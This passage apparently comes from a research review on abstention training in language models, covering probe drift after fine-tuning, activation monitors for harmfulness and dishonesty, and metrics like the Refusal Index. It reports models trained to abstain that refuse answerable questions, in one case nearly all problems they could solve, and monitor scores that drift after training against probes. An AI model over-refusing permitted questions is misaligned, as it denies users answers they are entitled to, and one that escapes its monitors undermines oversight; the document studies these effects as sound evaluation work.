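| 3 billion parameters, αNLI | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| 3 billion parameters, HellaSwag | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.893 |

This map from the new activations back to the old ones repaired most or all of the damage in the smaller model. On HellaSwag, where the larger model had no damage to repair, the map made its score slightly worse. Evaluators should therefore report the frozen probe's score both with and without the map.

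Luo and colleagues removed information from these prompts by replacing text with unrelated text. A direction could detect the replacement at layer 11, which they think is too early for a model to judge whether it has enough information. The high scores may therefore come partly from detecting mismatched text.

The most severe drops, to near chance, are in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, where probes recovered facts about synthetic stories, such as a character's location, from small eight-layer models trained from scratch. All three models tested showed the drop after 1,500 further training steps. However, that is a lot of training for models this small, since some complete runs in the same experiments took only 3,000 steps.

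Du and colleagues found that the true/false directions in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still worked after the extensive training that turns a base model into a chat model. The directions worked both in versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning and in the finished chat models. The tests used simple statements, such as one that places a city in a country.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They gave a model a false statement, replaced one of its activations with the activation from a matching true statement, and checked whether the model now classified the false statement as true. Activations from the base model almost always had this effect in the trained model, but activations from the trained model often didn't have it in the base model.

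Post-training therefore seems to have kept the model's original way of representing facts and added new ways. If so, a frozen probe would still work, but a refitted probe might rely partly on the additions.

### Whether a new probe recovers the information

In most of these experiments, the information was still there after the frozen probe failed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports a follow-up set of 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and a label-free map alone repaired all 111.

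In the story models, an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Three cases were later checkpoints of the same model, and six were pairs of separately trained models. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Changes along one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while changes along 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly everything. Moving the threshold or correcting a single direction would therefore not have restored these probes.

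The researchers fitted the map on about 7,000 pairs of activations, where each activation contained only 256 numbers. If each contained 4,096 numbers, an unrestricted map would need 4,097 coefficients for each number it predicts, so fitting it on 7,000 pairs would carry a serious risk of overfitting. Luo and colleagues' map can change activations along at most 64 directions, which reduces this risk.

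Information can also disappear, particularly if a special loss put it there. In another experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an extra loss trained Pythia-160M to keep track of which of 64 common words had appeared recently in the text. New probes could then detect the words with an average AUROC of about 0.99. The researchers removed the extra loss and continued ordinary language-model training. They fitted new probes at each stage:

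| Further training steps | AUROC after training with the extra loss | AUROC in a control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Most of the gain was gone after 250 steps, while the weaker signal in the control model, never trained with the extra loss, stayed the same. Applying the loss at every tenth step preserved much more of the gain, with an AUROC of about 0.87 after 2,000 steps. This was a single run on a small model, but it raises a concern about methods that push activations for known and unknown questions apart, like the one Yang and colleagues used. A refitted probe could score well right after such training and then lose much of its advantage during the next round of fine-tuning.

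A refitted probe's score can also stay almost the same while behavior changes a great deal. The harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* showed the familiar pattern in which a frozen probe's scores drift but a new probe still works. The paper's honesty experiments also measured behavior, which improved.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on the scores of dishonesty probes and kept updating the probes as the model's activations changed. New linear probes fitted after training had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. During training, the model's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere.

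The size of the honesty gain is uncertain because the test used 100 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.05, and because the researchers selected checkpoints partly by their honesty scores. But even the smallest gain is large compared with the change in AUROC.

The AUROC could not show the improvement because it started so close to 1 that it had almost no room to rise, and because the researchers fitted and tested the new probes on existing examples of honest and dishonest text rather than on the trained model's own answers. A higher MASK score also does not mean better self-knowledge, because MASK counts a model as honest when it sincerely states a false belief.

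### When a new probe looks too good

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports much larger gains from refitting, but most of them may have little to do with correctness. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters). One copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. New probes then separated the activations of the two copies with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

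The same procedure gave 0.72 to 0.84 for the original models, so the gain was 0.16 to 0.28. But the original comparison used activations from a single model on correct and incorrect answers. After fine-tuning, the two groups of activations also came from different models, so a probe could succeed by detecting which model produced them.

In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of the model on random data unrelated to whether answers were right or wrong. A probe told the copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. LoRA fine-tuning alone had changed them enough to produce a near-perfect score.

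Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions are almost perpendicular, but that is weak evidence. Each fine-tuning run may leave a different fingerprint, so the direction that separates the two control copies needn't match the one that separates the honest and dishonest copies. A shuffled-label control didn't reveal the problem either. Its AUROC was 0.495 to 0.500, as expected, because shuffling removes every link to the labels, including the fingerprint's.

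When tested on new questions, the probe still had an AUROC above 0.99 on MMLU exam questions for four of the five models, but it reached only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions for all five. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends on the wording of the questions, but if so, it should also have failed on MMLU. A probe that only recognized the fine-tuned copies of the models should have passed both tests. The paraphrase test may have differed from the others in some further way.

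Evaluators of abstention training can avoid this problem by fitting and testing the new probe on right and wrong answers from the same checkpoint. The probe then can't separate right from wrong by detecting which checkpoint produced each answer.

When evaluators pool answers from different checkpoints, a probe can score above chance just by detecting which checkpoint produced each answer. Suppose an original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the trained model gets 700 right, and evaluators fit one probe on all 2,000 answers. A probe that detected only the checkpoint would have an AUROC of 0.55, because more of the trained model's answers are right, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either checkpoint.

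### When the ranking survives but the decision does not

Luo and colleagues also trained a system to abstain, using a small network that edits a language model's activations without changing its weights. The system could choose one of two answers or "cannot answer". After training on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B declined too often on other datasets, refusing 26.9 percent of the answerable HellaSwag questions and 26 percent of the answerable αNLI ones.

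Its ranking was much better than its decisions. The probability it gave to "cannot answer" separated unanswerable from answerable questions with AUROCs between 0.918 and 0.970 across the tests. To reset the threshold, Luo and colleagues had the system decline the quarter of the questions with the highest probability, which matched the share that really lacked the necessary information. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the system answered correctly or rightly declined:

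| Test set | Built-in decision | After resetting the threshold | Untrained model with its own reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 68.2 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| αNLI | 73.3 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

Most of the apparent failure therefore came from the threshold. But once both systems had suitable thresholds, the trained system was no better than the original model, which had only been given a prompt offering the same three options. Resetting only the trained system's threshold would have hidden this.

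The threshold can improve with more varied training. When Luo and colleagues split the same number of training examples between MuSiQue and αNLI, the system's refusal rate on answerable HellaSwag questions fell to 9.9 percent. Resetting the threshold then brought no further gain on HellaSwag.

This experiment shows that a system can learn a cutoff that suits its training questions and fails on others. It doesn't show that a correctness probe keeps its ranking after abstention training, because it changed the dataset, not the language model's weights, and its labels record whether the prompt contains enough information.

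A small drop in AUROC can also hide a loss that matters in practice. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, the median AUROC of the probes for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of high-stakes prompts they caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. If a model is supposed to decline questions it would get wrong while almost never declining ones it would get right, evaluators should report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

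### Why the results disagree

The experiments on frozen probes differ in several ways at once:

| Training | Did training use the probe's score? | Where the probe reads | What the labels describe | The old probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From base model to chat model | No | A layer chosen for its role in judging truth | Whether a supplied statement is true | Its direction still works |
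| LoRA and QLoRA on instructions, safety or privacy | No | Last token of the prompt, six layers | The kind of prompt | AUROC falls by 0.05 or more in about half the tests |
| LoRA on αNLI | No | Just before the answer, one middle or later layer | Whether the prompt has enough information | Fails in the smaller model, holds in the larger |
| Further training on synthetic stories | No | The middle of a small network | Facts in the story | Near chance |
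| Training on harmfulness scores | Yes | Tokens of the response, one layer | Whether a response is harmful | Scores drift |

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since the true/false direction survived the long post-training that produces a chat model. The small story models were still learning their basic representations, which may have made those representations easier to reorganize. Llama and Mistral had already learned the facts in question, and post-training put little pressure on them to replace a representation that worked. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by training the same model at different stages.

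Training on the probe's score can't fully explain why frozen probes decline either. In four of the five rows, training never used the probe's score, and some of those probes still failed completely. A frozen probe's decline therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to satisfy the probe. Testing that would require two runs that differ only in whether the training signal includes the probe's score.

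Reading the response instead of the prompt does not reliably preserve a probe's performance after fine-tuning. In the tests of LoRA and QLoRA, probes that read the response lost at least as much performance as those that read the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced performance at most layers, and QLoRA reduced it most around the middle layers.

The choice of layer can affect a probe's score even without training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Luo and colleagues first selected layer 27 using a prompt that asked whether a passage contained enough information. The direction from that layer had an AUROC of 0.72 on the prompt that asked the model to answer. A direction fitted on another dataset and read at layer 18 reached 0.82 on the same questions. Researchers who pick a layer under one prompt and test under another could mistake this kind of loss for an effect of training.

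Changing the questions can lower a probe's accuracy even more. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe on TruthfulQA without changing the model. The probe classified 82.3 percent of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged only 54.4 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent. When they instead fitted probes on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70 percent. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

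If evaluators fit a frozen probe on one dataset and test the trained model on another, they may blame training for a drop in the probe's score that the original model would also have shown. They can avoid this mistake by testing the original model on the second dataset too.

Probes for true and false statements also have an easier task than correctness probes. Liu and colleagues supplied the answers, and many of the wrong ones were random options or written by GPT-4. The labels for such statements also stay valid after training, whereas the errors a model still makes may be the ones to which it assigns the most confidence. The stability that Du and colleagues found is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well a probe would rank those errors.

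### The missing test of abstention training

None of these seven studies tests a correctness probe that was fitted on a model's own graded answers and then used to choose which questions the model should learn to decline. An and colleagues used a probe this way, but they judged the result by the model's answers and refusals. Luo and colleagues trained abstention directly, with labels for missing information. Li and Gu followed frozen probes through training on unanswerable problems, but those probes detected missing premises. Prasad and colleagues used probe scores as a reward but read them from the untrained model.

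The result could differ when a probe supplies the abstention targets. In the LoRA tests, changes in the activations had no built-in connection to the frozen probe's scores. Targets from a probe would tie the model's refusals to that probe's scores, even where the scores are wrong.

Until someone runs this experiment, results from ordinary fine-tuning are the best available guide to how much drift to expect. A drop of 0.05 in a frozen probe's AUROC after LoRA training is unremarkable, since drops at least that large occurred in 43 percent of tests unrelated to abstention.

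## Behavioral tests of refusal that do not use the probe

A probe score doesn't show which questions a model refuses, and the model may not act on the signal the probe detects. Evaluators need only the model's replies and gold labels to test whether it refuses the questions it would get wrong.

### How the Refusal Index works

Pan and colleagues define the Refusal Index as the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of answering wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it is more likely to get right.

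A single reply reveals neither probability, so the researchers estimate the correlation from two passes. In the first, they put every question to the model, allow it to refuse, and grade each reply as correct, incorrect or refused. In the second, they repeat only the refused questions, tell the model that it must always answer, and grade these forced answers. The two passes together fill a two-by-two table. For the real gain in discrimination in the earlier 1,000-question example, the table is:

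| | Would be wrong | Would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Answered | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The estimate assumes every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's inclination to refuse and one for its tendency to get the question wrong. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a cutoff, and it errs when the second passes another. This Gaussian copula assumes a particular form for the link between refusal and error, but not for how either probability is distributed across questions.

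The totals fix the cutoffs. For the model to refuse 30 percent of questions, the first cutoff must lie 0.52 standard deviations above the average, and an error rate of 40 percent puts the second at 0.25. Only ρ is still unknown. Pan and colleagues choose the value that makes the table most likely, which here means the value that puts 24 percent of questions above both cutoffs. That value is 0.77. A standard formula then converts it to a rank correlation:

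Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

The result is 0.75. If the model refuses at chance, 120 of its 300 refusals are would-be errors. Since 0.12 = 0.30 × 0.40, refusals and errors coincide exactly as often as two unrelated events would, so ρ and the index are both 0. These are the results for all four cases in the example:

| | Refused | Refused and would be wrong | Expected from random refusals | Refusal Index |
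|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.40 |
| Only the threshold moved | 30% | 18% | 12% | 0.41 |
| Real gain in discrimination | 30% | 24% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Refusal at chance | 30% | 12% | 12% | 0 |

Like d′, the index hardly changes when only the threshold moves.

### What the index showed on 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets. One was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. These are some of the results on it:

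| Model | Correct, of all questions | Refused | Correct, of attempted questions | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, but Claude's refusals correlated more closely with its errors. Across the models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index.

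To test whether the Refusal Index depends on how often a model refuses, the researchers used four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. They then divided each measure's standard deviation across the prompts by its mean. Over five models, this ratio averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions, and 0.22 for the F-score, which combines that accuracy with the share of all questions answered correctly.

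The index was not equally stable for every model. For Gemma-3-12B the ratio was 0.23, and the model's listed SimpleQA score of 0.25 lies outside its 95 percent interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so the entry is unreliable. The index also ranked models less consistently than the F-score across eight test settings, scoring 0.47 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index barely changed, at 0.49, while the F-score fell to 0.39. For comparing two checkpoints of one model, stability across prompts matters more than consistent rankings of different models.

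That stability is also the best evidence for the Gaussian copula, because the index should drift as the refusal rate changes if the assumed shape were badly wrong. Pan and colleagues prefer the Gaussian because it fit better on average than three alternatives. A single two-by-two table can't show which copula is right, since only one number is free to vary once the row and column totals are fixed, and all four kinds of copula can match any positive association exactly.

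The other four datasets were PreciseWikiQA, with questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets that supply a misleading or inadequate passage. Five models averaged 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.56 when the passage supported a false statement, 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer, and 0.24 when passages contradicted each other. The last two sets have no correct answers, so the researchers mixed each half and half with PreciseWikiQA. The low scores on those two sets partly show that the models failed to recognize a defective passage, which is different from failing to recognize a gap in their own knowledge.

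To check the Refusal Index, which needs at most two replies per question, Pan and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and used the share of refusals to predict errors. Across models, the AUROC of these predictions correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index.

For Qwen3-32B, a linear probe had an AUROC above 0.91, while the Refusal Index on SimpleQA was 0.34. This gap may come from the different questions used, rather than from the model knowing its limits but not acting on them. The probe was tested on a mixed set of questions, and on that same set the share of refusals also had an AUROC above 0.91. Evaluators who want to compare a probe with refusals should use the same questions for both.

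### Comparing refusals at equal rates

A simpler way to remove the effect of the refusal rate is to hold it fixed. In the example, three of the four cases have 300 refusals, so we can rank them by how many of those refusals would have been wrong answers: 240 for the real gain, 180 when only the threshold moved, and 120 at chance.

Before training, the model refused 100 questions. Evaluators can use a more cautious prompt to raise that to about 300, then compare the original model with the trained one. If the original model refuses 180 questions it would have answered wrongly and the trained model refuses 240, training improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. If both refuse 180, changing the prompt would have worked as well as training.

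Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead use a confidence threshold to equalize the rates. They call the share of questions answered "coverage" and the comparison "matched coverage". At equal coverage, a lower error rate can only come from better answers or better choices about what to decline, and the formula given earlier separates the two. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes this analysis as a complement to its own method, which compares ways of adding abstention to a single model.

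The next table gives the error rate among answered questions, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. In each row, the semantic entropy thresholds are set so that the other two systems answer as often as the model trained to abstain. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its rewards during training.

| Abstention training method | Model trained to abstain | Starting model with a threshold | Model trained only for accuracy, with a threshold |
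|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than simply applying a threshold to the model they started from. TruthRL beat its starting model by 4.4 points, but it beat a model trained only to answer correctly by just 0.5. Accuracy training alone produced almost the same gain, so comparing TruthRL only with its starting model would have overstated the benefit of abstention training.

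The choice of confidence score also matters. When the starting model declined questions based on its average token log-probability, it would have answered only 59.5 percent of them incorrectly. A comparison using only this weaker score would have made TruthRL look 25 points better at choosing what to decline, although semantic entropy matched TruthRL.

The original model's refusal rate is usually easier to adjust than the trained model's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, from −0.5 to +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points across these rewards.

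The Refusal Index grades the trained model's forced answers, while the matched-coverage formula grades the starting model's answers to the questions the trained model declines. The formula avoids forcing answers from a model that has learned to refuse, but its grades can be out of date if the model learned some of those answers during training. In the earlier case where the trained model had learned the answers to 80 questions it still refused, the formula would count 80 percent of its refusals as well chosen, when only 53 percent are.

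A model can also lose more correct answers than the drop in its overall accuracy suggests, because corrected errors offset the losses. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, one version trained to abstain lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 errors on 5,626 answerable questions, which left it 0.37 percentage points less accurate than its starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lost 140 correct answers and corrected 33 errors, though it also declined many more of the unanswerable questions. Evaluators should therefore report losses and corrections separately.

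Even without matched refusal rates, the original model's scores on the declined questions can show whether refusals were poorly chosen. In *DeclineCraft*, Trust-Align 7B declined 401 answerable questions. Its base model scored 52.4 percent on those and 57.9 percent on all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 7B was no more accurate than its base model (57.4 against 60.5 percent). Like the smaller Trust-Align model, it had learned to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

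### A penalty that made a model refuse what it knew

Training can change a model's refusals a great deal without making them selective. *Honesty Is a Race* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Attempting and abstaining therefore pay the same when:

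λ = p/(1 − p)

The model's accuracy before training was 0.701, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. These are the results after 100 training steps at four penalties:

| Penalty, relative to break-even | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 4 times | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

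At four times the break-even penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its accuracy was probably above 90 percent on many of these problems, though eight successes don't prove that for any one of them. A model that used what it knew about each problem would have kept answering them. But because answering was a losing choice on average, the training pushed the model toward declining everything.

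Its wrong answers must have almost disappeared, so the training would have passed a test that counted only errors. The Refusal Index isn't much help here either, because the estimate is very imprecise with so few answered problems, and Pan and colleagues' code returns 0 by convention when a model refuses every question or none.

The run at 1.25 times break-even turned out differently because the model improved. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose above the required 75 percent within 40 steps, so answering became worthwhile again. The model was also selective, declining 11 percent of the held-out problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1 percent of the rest.

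### Refusals that depend on the available options

The form of a question can change how often a model refuses, without any training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three 2026 models on logic problems whose answer was always "True" or "False". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular", had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-answer multiple-choice questions made little difference.

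The models got 66.1 percent of the declined problems right when they could not decline, but this includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share a of the problems without guessing and gets half of the rest right by chance, its accuracy is a + (1 − a)/2. An accuracy of 66.1 percent therefore means that the models could answer about 32 percent of the declined problems without guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 percent depending on the model and dataset.

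However, the models did not decline problems at random. Without the extra option, they got 79.4 percent of all the problems right, so they must have scored about 86 percent on those they had not declined. The pattern was clearest for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, where it declined 69.4 percent of the problems. When it had to answer, it got 52.5 percent of those right, little better than guessing, compared with about 83 percent of the others. The extra option seems to have made the models much more likely to decline, but they still mostly declined the harder problems.

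Abstention training can make this habit much stronger. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. When refusals made up 1 percent or more of the training examples, the small models learned to choose an abstention option on most science questions, and in the worst case on 95 percent. The habit carried over to three other benchmarks. When the option was removed, the models were as accurate as before training.

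Rath says abstaining on these questions is never correct, because each has an answer. As a matter of self-knowledge, though, declining a question is reasonable if the model would get it wrong. A model that declines 95 percent of questions is justified only if it would get nearly all of them wrong. Removing the option to abstain restored the original accuracy, so these models had learned to choose that option rather than to recognize their errors.

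Rath also shows why the refusal rate alone is a poor check. In a simulation, he moved some of a model's refusals to other questions while keeping the total number the same. Comparing overall refusal rates detected a change in only 10 percent of the trials, while comparing refusals question by question detected one in 99 percent.

### Forced answers and random variation

Forced answers are least reliable for the models that abstention training changes most. In their second prompt, Pan and colleagues give the model ten answered examples and tell it not to refuse. They count any refusal as a wrong answer. Most of their models rarely refused under this prompt, but a model trained heavily to abstain might refuse often.

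Suppose the model that refuses at random still declines 60 of its 300 refused questions on the second pass. It would have answered 36 of those correctly, but they now count as errors. The Refusal Index rises from 0 to about 0.17, although the refusals are still random. Evaluators should report the number of repeated refusals and check whether the result holds without them.

Even when the model answers, the forced answer may not reflect what it knows. Pan and colleagues compared their prompts on questions that the model answered under both, and the grades agreed more than 90 percent of the time. That is reassuring for questions the model is willing to answer, but it is weaker evidence about the ones it declined, where an unnatural instruction is more likely to produce a careless guess.

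Refusals also vary from one run to the next. Rath tested untrained models on questions about people that lacked the information needed to answer, so declining was correct. Changing only the random seed turned between less than 1 percent and 27 percent of a model's refusals into answers that matched a stereotype. To count as an effect of training, a change in refusals should therefore be larger than the original model's variation between runs.

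This variation can also affect the Refusal Index. Suppose the hidden scores for refusal and error have a correlation of 0.60, but a fifth of the variance in the refusal score is random. The measured correlation would be about 0.54 and the index 0.52. Training that removed the randomness would raise the index to 0.58, even if the model had learned nothing about its limits. Evaluators can turn off random sampling for both checkpoints to avoid this.

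### What behavior leaves unexplained

A model with a high Refusal Index tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong, but the index doesn't measure how the model identifies them. The model may follow a simple rule that fails on other topics, as a Qwen model did in Kazei's tests when it refused only questions about recent events.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model abstains based only on a question's topic or wording. The researchers gave models the same 1,000 questions in two phases and let them abstain in the second. They fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the model's confidence, then added other possible causes, including a difficulty score from 20 runs of GPT-4o and a numerical representation of each question's text. If confidence still helps predict abstention after these additions, the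 model probably isn't relying on topic or wording alone.

The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The model could therefore have abstained on some questions because it suspected they had no correct answer, rather than because it was unsure of the answer. A prompt without this warning would avoid the problem.

Poor refusals don't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with prompts that offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. The best policy under this rule is to answer only when the probability of being right is above t. The models barely changed their choices with t, even when the researchers told them how likely their answer was to be correct. Given that probability, they didn't need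 to judge their own knowledge, so they failed to apply the rule.

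## Separating knowledge of limits from willingness to abstain

A model's refusals can improve while its probe stays accurate, even if its self-knowledge has not improved. This happens if the model already had a usable internal signal that it should decline but answered anyway, and training taught it to act on that signal. Li and Gu's method, AbstentionOPSD, is the clearest published example.

### Ten training steps on one problem

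Li and Gu trained three Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem, which was to find the cost of a 36-minute phone call. The price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, but the problem omits the price of the first 16 minutes.

At each of ten steps, the model wrote 32 responses to this problem. A frozen copy of the original model processed the same responses, with an added instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. Training then reduced the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities:

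loss = average over tokens of Σ p · log(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a next token, q is the frozen copy's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The model therefore learned to respond as if it had received the instruction. Li and Gu supplied no answers and no labels showing which problems are unanswerable.

They tested the models on 744 questions in math, history and science, of which 340 were answerable and 404 lacked necessary information. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

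| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Same training on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Training on the phone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3-8B improved by almost as much, from 47.8 to 85.9 percent of unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 53.5 to 64.1 percent.

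For Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone accounts for 28 of the 39 points gained. The instruction doesn't indicate which questions are unanswerable, so the original model could already identify about three quarters of them.

### Restoring the missing sentence

Li and Gu also trained a copy of the model on the same phone problem with the missing sentence restored, which made it solvable. The topic and amount of training were the same, and the wording was nearly identical. This copy showed no gain. It declined 45.8 percent of the unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than before training.

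Another solvable problem, about picking apples, did raise the share to 60.9 percent. Li and Gu treat this control as a failure too, but it produced more than a third of the full gain. Five short prompts with missing information but no numbers or math raised the share to 76.7 percent on average, so the effect doesn't depend on arithmetic.

Restoring the sentence also removes most of the training signal, because the instruction hardly changes the model's response to a complete problem and so leaves little difference for training to reduce. Two unanswerable problems on which the models barely disagreed also had almost no effect, at 47.3 and 49.3 percent. The gain therefore depends on using a problem where the instruction changes the model's response, and removing a sentence is one way to create such a problem.

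A stricter control would tell the frozen copy to decline a solvable problem. If the trained model then declined mostly unanswerable questions, a general push toward abstaining would be enough to explain the result.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Li and Gu tested whether training had improved detection by fitting linear probes on the original Qwen3-4B to separate complete problems from incomplete ones, then applying the same probes to the trained model. The mean AUROC across layers was 0.957 before training and 0.955 after.

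A language-model judge also read the models' written reasoning without the final answers. The original model's reasoning identified the missing information in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316 (42.7 percent). In one example, the reasoning stated that a question about physical therapy left out the number and length of the sessions, but the model then assumed one hour a week and answered $750. After training, the reasoning identified the gap in 356 questions, and the model still answered 16 of them (4.5 percent).

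Li and Gu conclude that training did not change how well the model detects gaps but improved how it responds to them. Most of the improvement fits this account. If the model had still identified the gap in 316 cases and only its rate of answering anyway had fallen, it would have avoided about 121 more unsupported answers. The model also recognized the gap in 40 additional cases, which accounts for about another 38 avoided answers.

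Those additional cases could reflect better detection or just more explicit wording. For a question about an unspecified physical system, the original model's reasoning mentioned that the system was missing, but the judge did not count this as recognition. The trained model's reasoning included an explicit statement that the question was impossible to answer, which the judge did count.

The probe result is also weaker than it appears from the two nearly equal numbers. The probes read activations just before the end of the reasoning, by which time the model had usually written that something was missing, so they may have detected this written conclusion rather than a separate, earlier signal. An AUROC of 0.957 leaves little room for improvement, and with only 84 test problems its standard error is a little over 0.02. Li and Gu did not refit the probes, so they could have missed a new signal.

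The refusal rates suggest that the threshold moved. If we treat unanswerable questions as the ones to refuse and apply the usual correction for zero counts, d′ is 2.90 before training and 2.91 after. The first figure is imprecise because the original model refused none of the answerable questions. If its true rate of refusing them were 0.9 percent, about the highest rate compatible with that result, d′ before training would have been 2.3, and training would have made the refusals more selective.

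None of this measures self-knowledge as defined at the start, because the labels record whether a question lacks information, not whether the model would get it wrong. The 340 answerable questions come closer:

| | Correct | Wrong or unfinished | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 308 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 296 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 313 | 27 | 0 |
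| Qwen3-8B after training | 303 | 28 | 9 |

In both models, the new refusals replaced correct answers on balance, and the number of errors did not fall. The numbers are small, and each model answered each question only once, but there is no sign that either model learned to decline questions it would get wrong.

This is unsurprising because a careful reader can see from the question that a premise is missing, whereas nothing in an ordinary question shows that the model doesn't know the answer. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method can't help with factual errors if neither the activations nor the instructed copy detects any uncertainty. They also found more false abstentions on difficult science questions, where a lack of knowledge can resemble missing information. They tested only one model family, with up to 8 billion parameters.

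### Misplaced thresholds and misread signals

The simplest reason a model might not act on a signal is a badly placed threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" on every trial, so its answers had an AUROC of 0.5. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. A better threshold would have closed most of the gap between the answers and the probe.

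*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for abstention. In ten models, it subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention from the highest score of any other token. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was still above zero, favoring an answer, on 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the parts of the network with the most influence on the margin made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. Some of that gain may come from a better threshold, because the comparison kept the model's own cutoff at zero.

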